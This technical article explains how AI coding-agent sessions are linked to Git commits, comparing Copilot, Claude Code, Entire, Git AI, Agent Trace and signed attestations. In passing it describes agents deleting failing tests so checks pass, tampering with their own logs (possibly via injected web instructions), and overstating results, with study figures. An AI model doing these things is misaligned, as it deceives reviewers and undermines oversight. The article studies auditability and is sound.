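
Maintainers who judge without a detector face the same uncertainty. Horikawa and colleagues describe a pull request to an open-source media player that changed 95 files and added 8,770 lines. The maintainer closed it as probably AI-generated, and more than 240 users endorsed the maintainer's comment. The contributor said that AI had only completed lines as they typed. The commits had no agent label and contained nothing else that could show who was right.

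Horikawa and colleagues recommend that projects require disclosure when a commit is made, for instance with an automated check that rejects commits without the right trailer. Such a check would stop people from leaving the trailer out by accident, but it can't verify that the trailer is true. The trailer's contents would also matter for tracing a bug, because an agent's name doesn't identify the session.

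## How is a commit linked to the agent session behind it?

To trace a bug to one run, a reader needs the session's URL or an ID that leads to its record. Copilot and Claude Code can include a link in the commit message to a session log on the vendor's server. A tool called Entire saves the session in the repository itself and puts an ID in the message. Another tool, Git AI, leaves the message unchanged and attaches a Git note that lists which lines came from which session.

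### An address on the vendor's server

The vendor of a cloud agent already keeps the session log, so the commit only needs to contain the log's address. Since 20 March 2026, Copilot's commits have had it in a trailer called `Agent-Logs-Url`. If Dana assigns the date bug to Copilot, the commit looks like this:

```
author Copilot <copilot@example.com>

Fix parsing of dates that put the day first

Agent-Logs-Url: (address of the session log)
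Co-authored-by: Dana Reyes <dana@example.com>
```

GitHub calls this a permanent link and suggests using it to understand a change during review or to trace it later in an audit. The log shows what GitHub describes as Copilot's "internal monologue" and the tools Copilot used to study the repository, edit the code and check the result. Someone who has only the pull request number can view the same log from a terminal, using `gh agent-task view` with the `--log` option.

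Dana can also send Copilot more instructions while it works, and it acts on them once the current tool call finishes. A session may therefore contain several prompts. If she pasted only her original request into the pull request as an explanation, reviewers wouldn't see a later message such as "leave the error text alone", which the session would include.

Claude Code adds a similar link when the session has a page on claude.ai. This applies to cloud sessions, which run on Anthropic's servers, and to Remote Control sessions, which run on the user's computer while the user steers them from a browser or phone. According to Anthropic's *Settings reference*, commits from these sessions get a `Claude-Session` trailer, and pull request descriptions get a link too. Had Dana fixed the bug through Remote Control, her commit might look like this:

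```
author Dana Reyes <dana@example.com>

Fix parsing of dates that put the day first

Co-Authored-By: Claude Sonnet 5 <noreply@anthropic.com>
Claude-Session: (address of the session on claude.ai)
```

The co-author line names the model in use when the agent made the commit. If a subagent (a helper that the main agent starts for part of a task) makes the commit, the line names the subagent's model. If one model planned a fix and another committed it in the same session, the line would name only the second, but the session link would lead to the work of both.

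Claude Code instructs the model to add the session link, as Codex does with its co-author line, so the link depends on the model following the instruction. Claude Code also instructs the model to give a user's attribution rules, for instance in a `CLAUDE.md` file, precedence over the default credit lines. Some projects use that file to ban AI credit in commit messages, and a model that interpreted such a ban broadly might also leave out the session link, although the link doesn't credit anybody. Users can also remove the link with a setting that Anthropic (2026) introduced in June.

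A commit from an ordinary Claude Code session in a terminal has no link to the session, since the log is a file on the developer's computer and has no web address. This is a large gap because local agents are also the most likely to work under a person's name.

Where the trailer exists, Git can list it for a whole project. This command prints each commit's short ID and its Copilot session, if it has one:

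```
git log --format="%h %(trailers:key=Agent-Logs-Url,valueonly)"
```

A rebase changes the commit's ID but copies its message, so the link remains. A squash can lose the link because, depending on the project's settings, the new message may omit the original trailers or put most of them in the middle of the text, where the command above won't find them. If the squashed commits came from two sessions, a message that keeps both addresses still doesn't show which code came from which session.

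### A record in the repository

Entire works with local agents too, and it doesn't depend on the agent's vendor keeping the log. It saves a copy of the session in the project's own repository. A developer first enables it for the repository and for each agent they use, and from then on it works as follows, according to Entire:

1. While the agent works, hooks in the agent's software collect the prompts, the transcript, the tool activity and the list of changed files.
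2. When somebody commits, a Git hook adds a trailer called `Entire-Checkpoint`, with an ID, to the commit message.
3. After the commit, Entire saves the collected material under that ID on a separate branch, `entire/checkpoints/v1`.

The saved material is called a checkpoint. Dana's commit would need only one extra line:

```
author Dana Reyes <dana@example.com>

Fix parsing of dates that put the day first

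Entire-Checkpoint: 7c1e9a04b2d6
```

A reader can look up `7c1e9a04b2d6` with Entire's command-line program or on its website to find the session that led to the commit. The main branch gets no extra commits or files. Depending on the settings, Entire can store checkpoints under their own Git reference instead of on a separate branch.

Sessions and commits don't always match one to one. If the agent makes three commits in a session, or Dana splits its work into three, each commit gets its own checkpoint ID, but the checkpoints can share the same transcript. Somebody investigating the second commit may have to find the relevant part of a long conversation. If Dana instead runs one agent on the parser and another on the documentation, then commits everything at once, the checkpoint contains both sessions. Entire shows the combined change next to the details of each session. It also records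 which changed lines came from an agent and which from a person, and the `entire blame` command displays this.

Developers have partial control over whether a commit is linked to a session. If Entire detects recent agent work during a commit, it may show the prompt "Link this commit to session context?" Answering "no" leaves the commit unlinked. A team that doesn't want to rely on each developer's answer can skip the prompt by setting `commit_linking` to `always` in a shared settings file.

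Even then, some commits get no checkpoint. Entire won't create one if nobody installed the hooks for the agent that did the work. It may also fail when a developer commits from a graphical Git program, because the program can't always find the `entire` command that the Git hook needs. Someone can attach the session later to recover the lost context, but this means that a person may have chosen which session goes with which commit, rather than the link being recorded automatically during the run.

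A rebase should leave this kind of link mostly intact. The checkpoint's ID isn't computed from the commit, so Dana's message still identifies the right checkpoint after the rebase. The checkpoint also stores the ID of the commit it was made for, which becomes outdated. A squash can remove this trailer in the same ways it can remove Copilot's.

A session kept in the repository can outlive the vendor's server and Dana's laptop, but it may also reach more people than she wants. If she pushes the checkpoints branch of a public project, anyone can read her prompts and whatever the agent's tools printed into the transcript. Copilot's log stays on GitHub's servers, so GitHub can restrict who sees it.

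### A note that follows each line

If two sessions contributed to the same commit, `git blame` can't separate their lines. Git AI, an open-source extension to Git, was built for this problem. Git AI describes the process in three stages:

1. After each tool call that edits a file or runs a shell command, a hook in the agent's software runs `git ai checkpoint`. Git AI compares the files with their previous state and marks the new lines as the agent's. It marks lines that a person typed between the agent's runs as human.
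2. When somebody commits, Git AI combines these marks into one list and attaches it to the commit as a Git note, under `refs/notes/ai`.
3. If the commit is later rebased, squashed or amended, Git AI writes a matching note for the new commit.

Suppose the agent rewrites lines 40 to 52 of `parser.py`, and Dana then rewords the error message on line 45 by hand. Her commit message doesn't mention an agent, but `git log --show-notes=ai` prints the note below it:

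```
author Dana Reyes <dana@example.com>

Fix parsing of dates that put the day first

Notes (ai):
    parser.py
      session_1 40-44,46-52
```

The list skips line 45 because Dana wrote it. Below the list, the note has a block of data about each session, with the agent, the model, the person who ran it and a field called `messages_url`. That field gives the location of the full session, which Git AI doesn't store in the repository. The session can be on the developer's computer, in Git AI's cloud service or on a server that the team runs. The note is shared along with the code, but someone who clones Dana's repository can read the session only if they have access to where it is stored.

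The agent's own software reports each edit to Git AI through hooks, so Git AI doesn't have to guess which code the agent wrote. The Git AI project rejects the kind of detector that Horikawa and colleagues tested as an "anti-pattern". For code that an agent writes through its tools, reporting should be far more reliable than detection, since there is no threshold to set and no risk of mistaking a person's style for a machine's. But Git AI can track only the edits that the hooks report. If Dana copies a function from a chatbot in her browser and pastes it into the parser, no hook runs, and Git AI attributes the function to her.

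Shell commands are another awkward case, because an agent can change a file by running a script instead of using its editing tool. Git AI's general description includes shell commands among the calls that trigger a checkpoint, but Git AI's *Claude Code* lists hooks only for the Write, Edit and MultiEdit tools. A team that depends on the line counts should test whether shell commands trigger checkpoints in its installed version.

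A rebase would normally leave the note behind, so in the third stage Git AI reacts to each operation, usually within a tenth of a second, to keep the note with the rewritten commit.

| Operation | What happens to the record of who wrote which lines |
|---|---|
| Rebase | Git AI copies it for the lines in the final version |
| Squash | Git AI merges the records of all the squashed commits |
| Amend | Git AI merges the old record into the amended commit |
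| Cherry-pick (copying one commit to another branch) | Git AI copies it for the lines that the commit inserts |
| Soft or mixed reset (undoing a commit but keeping its changes) | Git AI moves it from the note back to the uncommitted changes |
| Stash (setting changes aside for later) | Git AI moves it together with the changes |

The note in the second row improves on a trailer because it still shows who wrote each line after a squash, even when several sessions worked on the same file.

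The process has known gaps. Git AI lists three commands it doesn't fully support: `git mv`, which renames a file, and two rarer ones that rewrite or replace old commits. Merging on a hosting platform's website is a separate problem. When a reviewer presses "Squash and merge" on GitHub, GitHub's servers create the new commit, and the copy of Git AI on Dana's laptop isn't involved. Many teams merge every change this way, so they need to check that the notes reach the main branch.

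Git AI uploads and downloads the notes whenever a developer pushes or fetches. With hundreds of developers, these updates can collide, so Git AI recommends that large organizations move the notes to its hosted service, which means the record is no longer kept only in the repository.

### Git AI becomes part of OpenAI

In September 2026, OpenAI hired Git AI's founders. They joined the Codex team to build tools that show companies how well their agents perform and what the companies get for their spending on tokens, according to Four Signals' *Same mission, bigger stage* (2026), which summarizes a report in The New Stack. The banner on Git AI's *Track AI Code all the way to production* says that Git AI itself "is now part of OpenAI".

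Little has changed so far for people who use only the open-source program. In early November the website still offered it for Codex and its competitors, including Claude Code, Cursor, Copilot and Gemini. It works offline without a login, and the notes it has already written are ordinary Git data that no company can withdraw.

The move matters more to companies that use the paid version. That version stores prompts, calculates the share of AI-written code in each pull request and links token use to it. It can also trace a failure in production to the session that caused it. Companies use such figures to decide which agent to buy, and OpenAI now owns the tool that measures both its own agent and its competitors' agents. Nothing suggests that OpenAI has skewed the results, but a company comparing Codex with Claude Code has a new reason to check them. If the company uses Git AI's cloud service,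 OpenAI may also be storing its sessions with other vendors' agents. The company can avoid this by hosting the service itself.

Git AI also relies on hooks in products that OpenAI doesn't control, so someone has to update it when those products change. It's unclear whether OpenAI will keep paying to support its competitors' agents, but others could take over the program because it's open source.

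### Agent Trace, a shared format

Copilot's trailer, Entire's checkpoints and Git AI's notes all have different layouts, so a program that reads one can't read the others. In January 2026 Cursor proposed a common format in *Agent Trace*, a specification that defines what a record of AI-written code should contain. Any agent or tool may produce these records.

A record for Dana's fix could look like this:

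```
{
  "version": "0.1.0",
  "id": "3f0c6a52-8d1b-4e7a-9c25-61b7d4e0f983",
  "timestamp": "2026-12-01T10:12:00Z",
  "vcs": {
    "type": "git",
    "revision": "e5d81c07a94b3f26d0c7719e4ab8523f60d19c7e"
  },
  "tool": { "name": "coding-agent", "version": "2.4.0" },
  "files": [
    {
      "path": "parser.py",
      "conversations": [
        {
          "url": "(address of the conversation)",
          "contributor": {
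            "type": "ai",
            "model_id": "example/model-1"
          },
          "ranges": [
            { "start_line": 40, "end_line": 44,
              "content_hash": "murmur3:5b90e3c1" },
            { "start_line": 46, "end_line": 52,
              "content_hash": "murmur3:c27d18fa" }
          ],
          "related": [
            { "type": "prompt", "url": "(address of the prompt)" }
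          ]
        }
      ]
    }
  ],
  "metadata": { "post_processing_tools": ["formatter@3.0.0"] }
}
```

| Field | What it contains | Required? |
|---|---|---|
| `version` | The version of the Agent Trace format | Yes |
| `id` | A unique ID for this record | Yes |
| `timestamp` | When the tool made the record | Yes |
| `vcs` | The version-control system and the ID of the commit | No |
| `tool` | The name and version of the agent's software | No |
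| `files` | Each file's path and the conversations that contributed to it | Yes |
| `url` | The address of the conversation | No |
| `contributor` | `human`, `ai`, `mixed` or `unknown`, and optionally the model | No |
| `ranges` | The first and last line of each block from that conversation | Yes |
| `content_hash` | A fingerprint of the block's text | No |
| `related` | Addresses of other material, such as the session or a single prompt | No |
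| `metadata` | Anything else the vendor wants to add | No |

To find out where a line came from, a reader identifies its commit with `git blame`, looks up the record for that commit and file, and searches for the range that includes the line. The record uses line numbers from the time of the commit. If somebody has since added ten lines at the top of `parser.py`, line 52 in the current file may be line 42 in the record. `git blame -n` prints the old number.

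The content hash lets a tool recognize code that has moved. If Dana cuts lines 46 to 52 out of the parser and pastes them into another file, their text still has the same hash. The hash no longer matches if somebody edits the block or a formatter changes its spacing. Murmur3, the function in Cursor's examples, is built for speed and does not protect against forgery.

The `contributor` field is coarse. Cursor defines `mixed` as AI output that a person edited, or human code that an AI edited. A block where Dana fixed one typo and a block she almost completely rewrote could both get this label.

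A more serious weakness is how little the format requires. Cursor's example of a minimal valid record states only that an AI wrote lines 1 to 50 of a file, and gives no commit, tool, model or conversation. A tool can therefore follow the specification fully and record no more about the session than a co-author line does. Cognition's *Agent Trace* (2026), an announcement of support from the company behind Devin, describes the format as a guarantee that a project can always get back to the context behind its code, but that would require the `url` field to be mandatory.

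The specification also has an error that shows how early a draft it is. Its formal rules require a two-part version number, such as `0.1`, but all the complete example records use `0.1.0`. A program that strictly enforced the rules would reject those examples, including the minimal "valid" one.

### What Agent Trace leaves out

Cursor lists four things that the format deliberately doesn't do:

- It doesn't track who legally owns the code or its copyright.
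- It doesn't record which training data influenced the model's output.
- It doesn't judge whether the AI's contribution is any good.
- It doesn't require any particular interface for showing the records.

The first two mean a record wouldn't help Dana with the doubts that the Developer Certificate of Origin raises about AI-written code. It could show that the agent wrote line 46, but not whether the model copied that line from somebody else's project.

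The record also leaves out the conversation and gives only its web address. Cognition argues that conversations are impractical to store in each record because they can be very long and include images. Every agent vendor already had some kind of web address for a conversation, so the format could use that. Keeping the text elsewhere also helps keep personal and other sensitive information out of the records. Entire made the opposite choice, and Dana's public transcript is the kind of problem Cognition had in mind. However, Cognition's approach makes the record depend on a server that someone else may control.

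Cursor doesn't define where to store the records either, but suggests local files, Git notes or a database. A file inside the same commit wouldn't work if the record includes the commit's ID, because adding the file would change that ID. Leaving the choice open makes the format easy to adopt, but undermines the goal of letting any tool read any other tool's records. If Dana's agent saves its records in a database and her colleague's editor searches only Git notes, the editor won't find them, although both tools follow the specification.

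Cursor's specification also leaves open how to handle rewritten history. It identifies a Git commit by its 40-character ID, which changes with every rebase or squash. For Jujutsu, a newer version-control system, it uses a change ID that stays the same when someone amends or rebases the change. Git has no built-in equivalent. Cursor expects different tools to try their own solutions, which may influence a later version of the specification.

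When an agent runs a script that generates code, Cursor wants tools to attribute that code to the agent. It suggests comparing the files before and after the script runs, much as Git AI does.

### Who has adopted it

Cognition's announcement of 29 January 2026 lists Agent Trace's early supporters as Cursor, Cloudflare, Vercel, Git AI, Google's Jules, Amp and OpenCode, "and others". It doesn't name Anthropic, OpenAI or GitHub, whose agents account for many of the labelled commits in public projects. However, Cursor supplies sample code that works with Claude Code, so users can produce Agent Trace records for it without Anthropic's involvement.

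In April the consultancy Thoughtworks (2026) rated the format "Assess" in its Technology Radar, a regular review of tools and methods. The rating means the format is worth looking into, and is weaker than "Trial" or "Adopt". Thoughtworks saw early signs of adoption, with support from the coding agents Cline and OpenCode, and described Git AI as an implementation. Git AI fits that description only loosely, because its documented notes contain much of the same information in a different layout. A program written for Agent Trace records would have to convert them first.

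At the end of November 2026, the specification was still at version 0.1.0 and marked "RFC" (request for comments), with no new version in ten months. It may still be in use, but questions that Cursor left open in January, such as how to handle a rebase, are still open. For now, a developer who wants to trace a line of code to a session has to know which tool the project used.

### The designs compared

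| Design | Where the session record is | Does the link reach single lines? | Does it include tool outputs? | What happens when history is rewritten? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot's `Agent-Logs-Url` | GitHub's servers | No, only the commit | Not in the commit; the linked log shows the tools Copilot used | A rebase keeps the link, but a squash may lose it |
| Claude Code's `Claude-Session` | claude.ai, for cloud and Remote Control sessions | No, only the commit | Not in the commit; a reader has to open the session | A rebase keeps the link, but a squash may lose it |
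| Entire's checkpoints | The project's repository, apart from the main branch | Yes, it separates an agent's lines from a person's | Yes, if the agent's transcript contains them | A rebase keeps the ID, but a squash may lose it |
| Git AI's notes | The developer's computer, Git AI's cloud or the team's server; the note itself is in the repository | Yes, it gives the session for each line | Not in the note, which links to the session | Git AI updates the note after local operations; merges on a website need checking |
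| Agent Trace | Wherever the optional address leads | Yes | Not in the record | Each tool decides |

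## Does the link show which prompt and tool outputs produced the change?

Suppose one of Dana's colleagues reads the date fix and wants to check the sentence "All tests pass". The colleague can download that exact version of the project and run all the tests, but this would show only whether the code passes today on the colleague's computer. To see which tests the agent ran, what they printed and what Dana had asked for, the colleague has to follow the session link.

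### An address is not a digest

Dana's signature covers the log's address but not the log itself. A digest, a short fingerprint computed from the log, would reveal any change to it, but neither Copilot's trailer nor Claude Code's contains one.

Entire's trailer has the same weakness, even though the session is in the repository. Entire creates the checkpoint's ID before it saves the session, so the ID can't be a digest of the session. Someone with permission to push could replace the checkpoints branch with an edited copy, and the ID in Dana's commit message would then lead to the edited session.

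Two copies of a session can differ even if nobody tampered with them. Entire tries to remove passwords and keys from a transcript before saving it, so the repository's copy may not match the one on Dana's laptop.

### Who can open the log, and for how long

By default, GitHub shares Copilot cloud sessions with everyone who has access to the repository. Copilot sessions on a developer's own computer start out private, but the developer can share them with the project's collaborators, who then see the prompts, responses and file changes.

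| Session record | How long it lasts | Can the user delete it? |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot cloud agent | The life of the account | No, only archive it |
| Claude Code on the web | Depends on the plan; 30 days is standard for businesses | Yes, at any time |
| Claude Code on the user's computer | Up to 30 days, unless the user changes this | Yes |
| Cursor cloud agent | No stated limit | No, only archive it |
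| Entire checkpoint | As long as the repository keeps it | Yes, with permission to change the branch |

The first row's retention period comes from *Demystifying GitHub Copilot Security Controls* (jorgebalderas, 2025), a post on a Microsoft blog. Copilot's cloud agent is the best case for Dana's colleague because Dana can't delete the log. She could delete a session in Claude Code on the web, and Anthropic warns that this permanently removes the session's data. The commit would still have its `Claude-Session` trailer, but the link would no longer open the session.

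Some companies want agent session logs deleted automatically, which would break the links to those sessions in older commits. In the Cursor forum thread *Retention of cloud agent sessions*, a customer asked for deletion after a month or even two weeks, because the agent may read private data about the company's own customers. Cursor replied that it didn't yet offer this.

A log can also survive but leave out tool outputs. Microsoft's *Query session history with chronicle* lists what VS Code saves in its searchable history of chat sessions: up to 1,000 characters of each user message, up to 5,000 of each reply, and the paths of files the agent touched. The list doesn't include command output. In Dana's case, this history would contain the agent's claim that all tests passed but not the line "14 passed".

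GitHub's *Copilot agent session streaming is now in public preview* (2026) announces that some enterprise customers can also have prompts, responses and tool calls sent to their own systems from every version of Copilot, including those that run on developers' computers. A company that saved this data as it arrived would still have it after a developer deleted the local session. A company without this data would get little help from the usual audit log, because GitHub leaves out the prompts that people send to Copilot locally.

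### One session, many commits

Even with a complete log, the colleague has to find the part that produced the date fix. The best evidence on how hard this is comes from *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), which collected almost 18,000 sessions from 707 public repositories whose developers had published their Entire checkpoints. The sessions contain more than 229,000 prompts and 2 million tool calls, an average of about 13 prompts and 110 tool calls each.

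Baumann and colleagues could compare only 47.7% of the sessions with the code that reached the project. In the rest, sessions and commits overlapped, so it was unclear which session had produced which lines. A person reading a single commit might do better than an automatic method, but would have to read every session involved.

Prompts don't match commits neatly either. In *Between the Commits*, Leith (2026) studied a project in which 46% of the user's instructions combined two or more requests. One instruction told the agent to commit its changes once the tests passed, update the to-do list, advise on splitting a long file and look for other long files. Even with a link to that exact prompt, a reader would have to work out which request led to which change.

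The agent may also have delegated part of the work to a subagent, as it did with at least one task in 48% of the Claude Code sessions in SWE-chat. GitHub says Copilot's log viewer has collapsed subagents' activity by default since March 2026, so if a subagent ran the tests, the colleague has to expand that section to see the result.

A commit can have a checkpoint even if a person wrote all of its code. In 25.0% of the SWE-chat sessions, people wrote all the committed code and used the agent for other things, such as explaining existing code or running Git commands. Counting commits with an `Entire-Checkpoint` trailer would therefore overstate how many contain AI-written code.

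SWE-chat has few sessions for most of its projects. When Leith examined the 205 repositories of its first release in August 2026, the median repository had eight sessions, and 17.6% had only one. In 57.1% of the repositories, no commit in the project's history counted as AI-authored. The dataset has since more than tripled, but about 16% of its sessions still come from Entire's own repository. It shows how sessions relate to commits for early users of one tool, but few of its projects have sessions for most of their code.

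It also leaves out abandoned work. If a user discards everything the agent did, there is no commit and Entire publishes no session. Suppose Dana's first agent had run every test, found that the date fix broke the calendar export, and failed to repair it. If she discarded that work and started over with a new agent, the link in her final commit would lead only to the second session, where 14 tests passed.

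### Edits after the agent has finished

The code in a commit often differs from what the agent wrote. Baumann and colleagues replayed the agents' edits in order, compared the result with each commit, and found that only 59.4% of the lines the agents produced ended up in the commits. People deleted 29.8% before committing, and the agents themselves had rewritten most of the other missing lines. A colleague who searches Dana's session for line 46 may therefore find several drafts of it.

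Git AI's notes are meant to solve this by tracking single lines, but ordinary editing can defeat them. In a description from late 2025, Git AI listed several gaps that it was working to close:

- If someone copies an agent's function into another file, the copy loses its link to the session.
- If a formatting program changes the layout of an agent's lines, the note may list them as human.
- If someone undoes an edit and then redoes it, the note may no longer be right.

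Many projects run a formatter before every commit. If Dana's formatter re-indented lines 46 to 52, the note might attribute them to her, and a colleague investigating line 48 would find no session. Git AI was also developing a bot to rebuild notes after a squash on a hosting platform's website. GitHub accepts the notes but doesn't display them on its website, so a reviewer there wouldn't see that a note was missing a line.

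Entire considers line-by-line records fragile for these reasons, and prioritizes keeping the whole transcript and linking to it from the commit. This link is harder to break, but readers have to do more of the searching themselves.

Later edits can also make the recorded test results out of date. In the Git AI example, Dana reworded the error message on line 45 after the agent had finished, so the output "14 passed" came from tests run before her edit. If a test checks the exact wording of that message, the committed version could fail it, even though the log is genuine and the agent reported the result correctly.

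### When the link is never made

A tool can also silently fail to record a link. One user of Entire 0.5.1 made five commits in one Claude Code session, and only two got a trailer. After each commit, Entire deleted a temporary branch it needed for the next one. The Git hook discarded error messages, so the user saw no warning. The next release added diagnostic logging for failed links, which helps users investigate but doesn't restore missing trailers.

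The three commits without trailers would look like human work to a reader, especially next to two that had them. This is worse than having no tracking, because a project that uses Entire gives people a reason to believe that a commit without a trailer was written by a human.

The same thing can happen after a successful commit. SvenMeyer's *Rewording commits can silently break Entire linkage when Entire-Checkpoint trailers are dropped* describes a user rewriting five commits to reword three of them. The three new messages didn't include the trailer, so those commits lost both their session and their AI label on Entire's website. The other two kept their links because their messages hadn't changed. Entire has since released a fix to preserve links when someone rewrites history.

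A commit can also have a trailer for a session that hasn't been uploaded. Entire normally uploads the session when the developer pushes the code, but a failed upload doesn't stop the push. According to Entire's *Run a checkpoint health check*, Entire warns the developer and keeps the session on their computer. Dana's colleague would see the trailer on GitHub but couldn't look up the session. Entire also can't record some agents, such as Copilot in VS Code or on GitHub's website, though it can record Copilot's command-line version.

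When a developer attaches a session by hand, Entire offers to amend the latest commit with the usual trailer, so a link Dana added herself could look the same as one the hooks recorded. If she picked the wrong session, the trailer alone wouldn't reveal the mistake.

### A log that the agent can edit

A local agent's log is on the same computer where the agent runs commands. GitHub says Copilot's command-line version records its prompts, responses and tools on the user's machine, and Claude Code does much the same. Unless a sandbox prevents it, an agent with Dana's access to her files can change or delete its own log. Malicious instructions hidden in a web page could cause it to do so. A careless cleanup script could also delete the log.

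Copying the log elsewhere protects it only from later changes. If Entire saves a transcript when Dana commits, the saved copy will include any changes already made to the file on her laptop, but not those made afterward. A vendor that runs the agent on its own servers can write the log outside the agent's environment, which removes this risk, but Dana's colleague then has to trust the vendor to have recorded everything.

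### The claim, the output and the rerun

For the sentence "All tests pass", a project can have three pieces of evidence, and they answer different questions.

| Evidence | In Dana's case | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's message | "All tests pass" | What the agent claimed |
| The recorded tool output | "14 passed", from `test_dates.py` | What one test run printed, if the log is genuine |
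| A rerun by the project's test server | A result for every test file | Whether the committed code passes the tests there |

Before relying on the recorded output, the colleague has to check the order of events. If the agent edited the parser again after the tests ran, "14 passed" applies only to an earlier version.

Many projects have a test server that avoids this problem. It downloads the proposed commit and runs a fixed set of tests whenever somebody opens a pull request. Its result doesn't depend on the accuracy of the agent's report, on Dana's laptop or on the session log. If the colleague only wants to know whether the date fix broke another test, the server's result is the best evidence of the three.

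But the server has no record of what Dana asked for or which session produced the code. It also runs whatever tests are in the commit, including any that the agent wrote or changed. If the agent had deleted a failing test, the server could still report that every test passed. The session record would show when the agent deleted the test and what had failed just before.

### How reliable is an agent's account of its work?

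Leith's study is a rare attempt to check an agent's statements against both the session and the code. It covers Extractor, a real tool that examines Apple's compiled programs and works out the undocumented format of the data they exchange. Claude wrote all of its code, about 21,000 lines of Python and a similar amount of test code, in 210 commits and 25 sessions. The user gave 678 instructions over several weeks.

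Leith first looked for mistakes that the agent had made and fixed before committing, since Git has no record of these. A program searched the session logs for a failed test run followed by an edit and then a successful run of the same tests. Some matches were not real mistakes, because Claude sometimes broke the code on purpose to check that a test would fail, then restored it. Claude Sonnet 5 therefore read each case to separate these checks from real mistakes, and a person reviewed every case it classed as a mistake and corrected two.

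| What the tests revealed | Code-writing events | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No failure | 90 | 85.7% |
| A mistake in a new test | 8 | 7.6% |
| A mistake in the program | 4 | 3.8% |
| An existing test that Claude hadn't updated after a correct change | 3 | 2.9% |

Of the 105 events, 15 (14.3%) contained a mistake, and over half of the mistakes were in the tests. The figure leaves out any mistake that the tests missed, so it doesn't measure how much of Claude's code was wrong. It also leaves out events whose logs no longer existed. Claude Code had deleted some logs after 30 days, before Leith realized that it would.

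The second part of the study checked what Claude told the user:

1. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol split Claude's 678 responses into 9,967 parts. Leith kept the 6,818 that a reader would be most likely to notice, such as closing paragraphs and summary tables.
2. Language models sorted these parts into four types of claim, and set aside opinions, questions and statements of intent.
3. A program collected evidence by rerunning code, searching files and tracing the Git history. Claude Sonnet 5 could add more evidence, and the process continued until it found nothing new.
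4. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each scored a sample of about 3,900 claims.

The models judged facts and explanations against the code as it was at the time. They judged diagnoses and proposed fixes by what happened later, such as whether the fix worked.

| Type of claim | Accurate, according to Claude | Accurate, according to GPT |
|---|---|---|
| A single fact, such as the number of tests passed | 94.3% | 94.4% |
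| How existing code works | 91.1% | 89.5% |
| What caused a problem | 89.3% | 90.5% |
| A proposed fix | 79.4% | 79.8% |

The last row understates Claude's accuracy because it counts a proposal as inaccurate even if the user simply decided against it. Without those proposals, the figures are 93.4% and 92.2%.

A response usually contains several claims, so it is more likely to contain an error than a single claim is. Excluding proposed fixes, Claude scored 23.0% of responses as having at least one error, and GPT scored 21.6% that way. The true share may be higher because the models scored only a sample of the claims.

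"All tests pass" belongs in the table's first row, where about one claim in 18 was wrong. Leith doesn't report claims about tests separately, so that rate may not apply to them. Copying a number from a test run may well be easier than the other tasks in that row. In one of Leith's examples, Claude wrote that four functions ran "millions of times", but it had counted the calls 33 seconds earlier and the highest count was 296,681. Anyone who compared the message with the tool output could have caught the error.

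The log alone was not enough to uncover other errors. Claude once correctly predicted which nine fields of the output would change but gave the wrong reason. This became clear only 13 minutes later, when Claude was fixing tests that still failed. A reader who followed a link to the first message and read only that would have believed the explanation.

Leith's main caveat is that the study covers one project. All the code came from one company's models, and agents from other companies may make different mistakes. The scorers were also models, and one judged claims made by models from its own family. However, the two scorers gave nearly identical results, and a person who checked 400 of the verdicts agreed with 93% to 98% of them, depending on the type of claim. The accuracy figures exclude claims that the scorers couldn't reproduce, so they don't show how often the evidence was insufficient.

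Baumann and colleagues report a lower figure from *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, in which the research group Transluce found that agents oversold their success in 1.8% of SWE-chat sessions. Leith used a broader measure, counting any factual error, including harmless ones.

### Which of the four questions the links answer

| Question | Does a session link answer it? |
|---|---|
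| Which account made the change? | No. The platform's push log does. |
| Has the commit been altered? | No. Its ID and signature can show this. |
| Which session produced it? | Often, if the link exists and leads to the right record. The reader still has to find the prompt. |
| Is the record of that session complete and true? | No. |

For the date fix, the link gives Dana's colleague enough evidence to correct the commit message. No account name or signature could provide that evidence. To rely on the log, the colleague has to trust GitHub if the agent ran in GitHub's cloud, or Dana and every program on her laptop if the agent ran on her laptop.

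## What would a signed record of the session add?

A signed digest of the session log would let Dana's colleague check that the log hasn't changed since someone signed the digest. The colleague would then need to place less trust in whoever keeps the log.

### How to tie a log to a commit

The method uses a hash function H and a pair of keys, the same tools that sign a commit. If L is the session log:

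1. A program computes the log's digest, d = H(L).
2. It writes a statement S that contains the commit's ID, the log's address and d.
3. It signs the statement with a private key: σ = Sign(sk, S).

Before the merge, a second program downloads the log and makes three checks. The downloaded copy is L′, since it may have changed:

Verify(pk, S, σ) = valid

commit ID in S = ID of the proposed commit

H(L′) = d

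The first check fails if someone has edited the statement or signed it with a key that the project doesn't accept. The second prevents Dana from reusing a statement made about another commit. The third fails if even one character of the log has changed, so anyone who altered the line "14 passed" would need access to the key to sign a new statement.

The statement has to be stored outside the commit because it contains the commit's ID, which would change if the statement were added. The log is also unfinished when the commit is made, since the output of the commit command and the agent's closing message come afterwards.

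A signed, machine-readable statement of this kind is called an attestation. Build systems already use a common attestation format called in-toto. An in-toto statement has a subject (the thing it describes, identified by a digest), a predicate (the claims about that thing) and a predicate type, which specifies the kind of claims the predicate contains. A wrapper called DSSE contains both the statement and its signature. Existing software can therefore check the signature on any in-toto statement, but someone still has to define which claims a statement about an agent session should contain.

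### Agentic Process Evidence

*Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) proposes such a definition, with two kinds of file: a log for each session, and a signed statement that connects one or more logs to a commit.

| Field in the session log | What it contains | Required? |
|---|---|---|
| `sessionId` | The session's ID | Yes |
| `parentSessionId` | The session that started this one, for example when an agent starts a subagent | No |
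| `affectedEntities` | What the session produced or handled, such as a commit | No |
| `provider.harness` | The name and version of the agent's software | Yes |
| `provider.agent` | The agent's own ID, name and version | No |
| `provider.languageModels` | The model that the software requested and the one that actually ran | No |
| `timeline` | The events in order, each with an ID, a type and a time | Yes, at least one event |

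The events include prompts, the agent's reasoning, its replies, and tool calls. Each finished tool call has two events, one with the arguments and one with the result. In Dana's log, the test run would look like this:

```
{
  "eventId": "evt_14",
  "event": "preToolUse",
  "ts": "2026-12-01T10:09:31Z",
  "tool_use_id": "call_5",
  "tool_name": "Bash",
  "tool_input": { "command": "pytest test_dates.py" }
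},
{
  "eventId": "evt_15",
  "event": "postToolUse",
  "ts": "2026-12-01T10:09:34Z",
  "tool_use_id": "call_5",
  "tool_name": "Bash",
  "tool_result": "14 passed"
}
```

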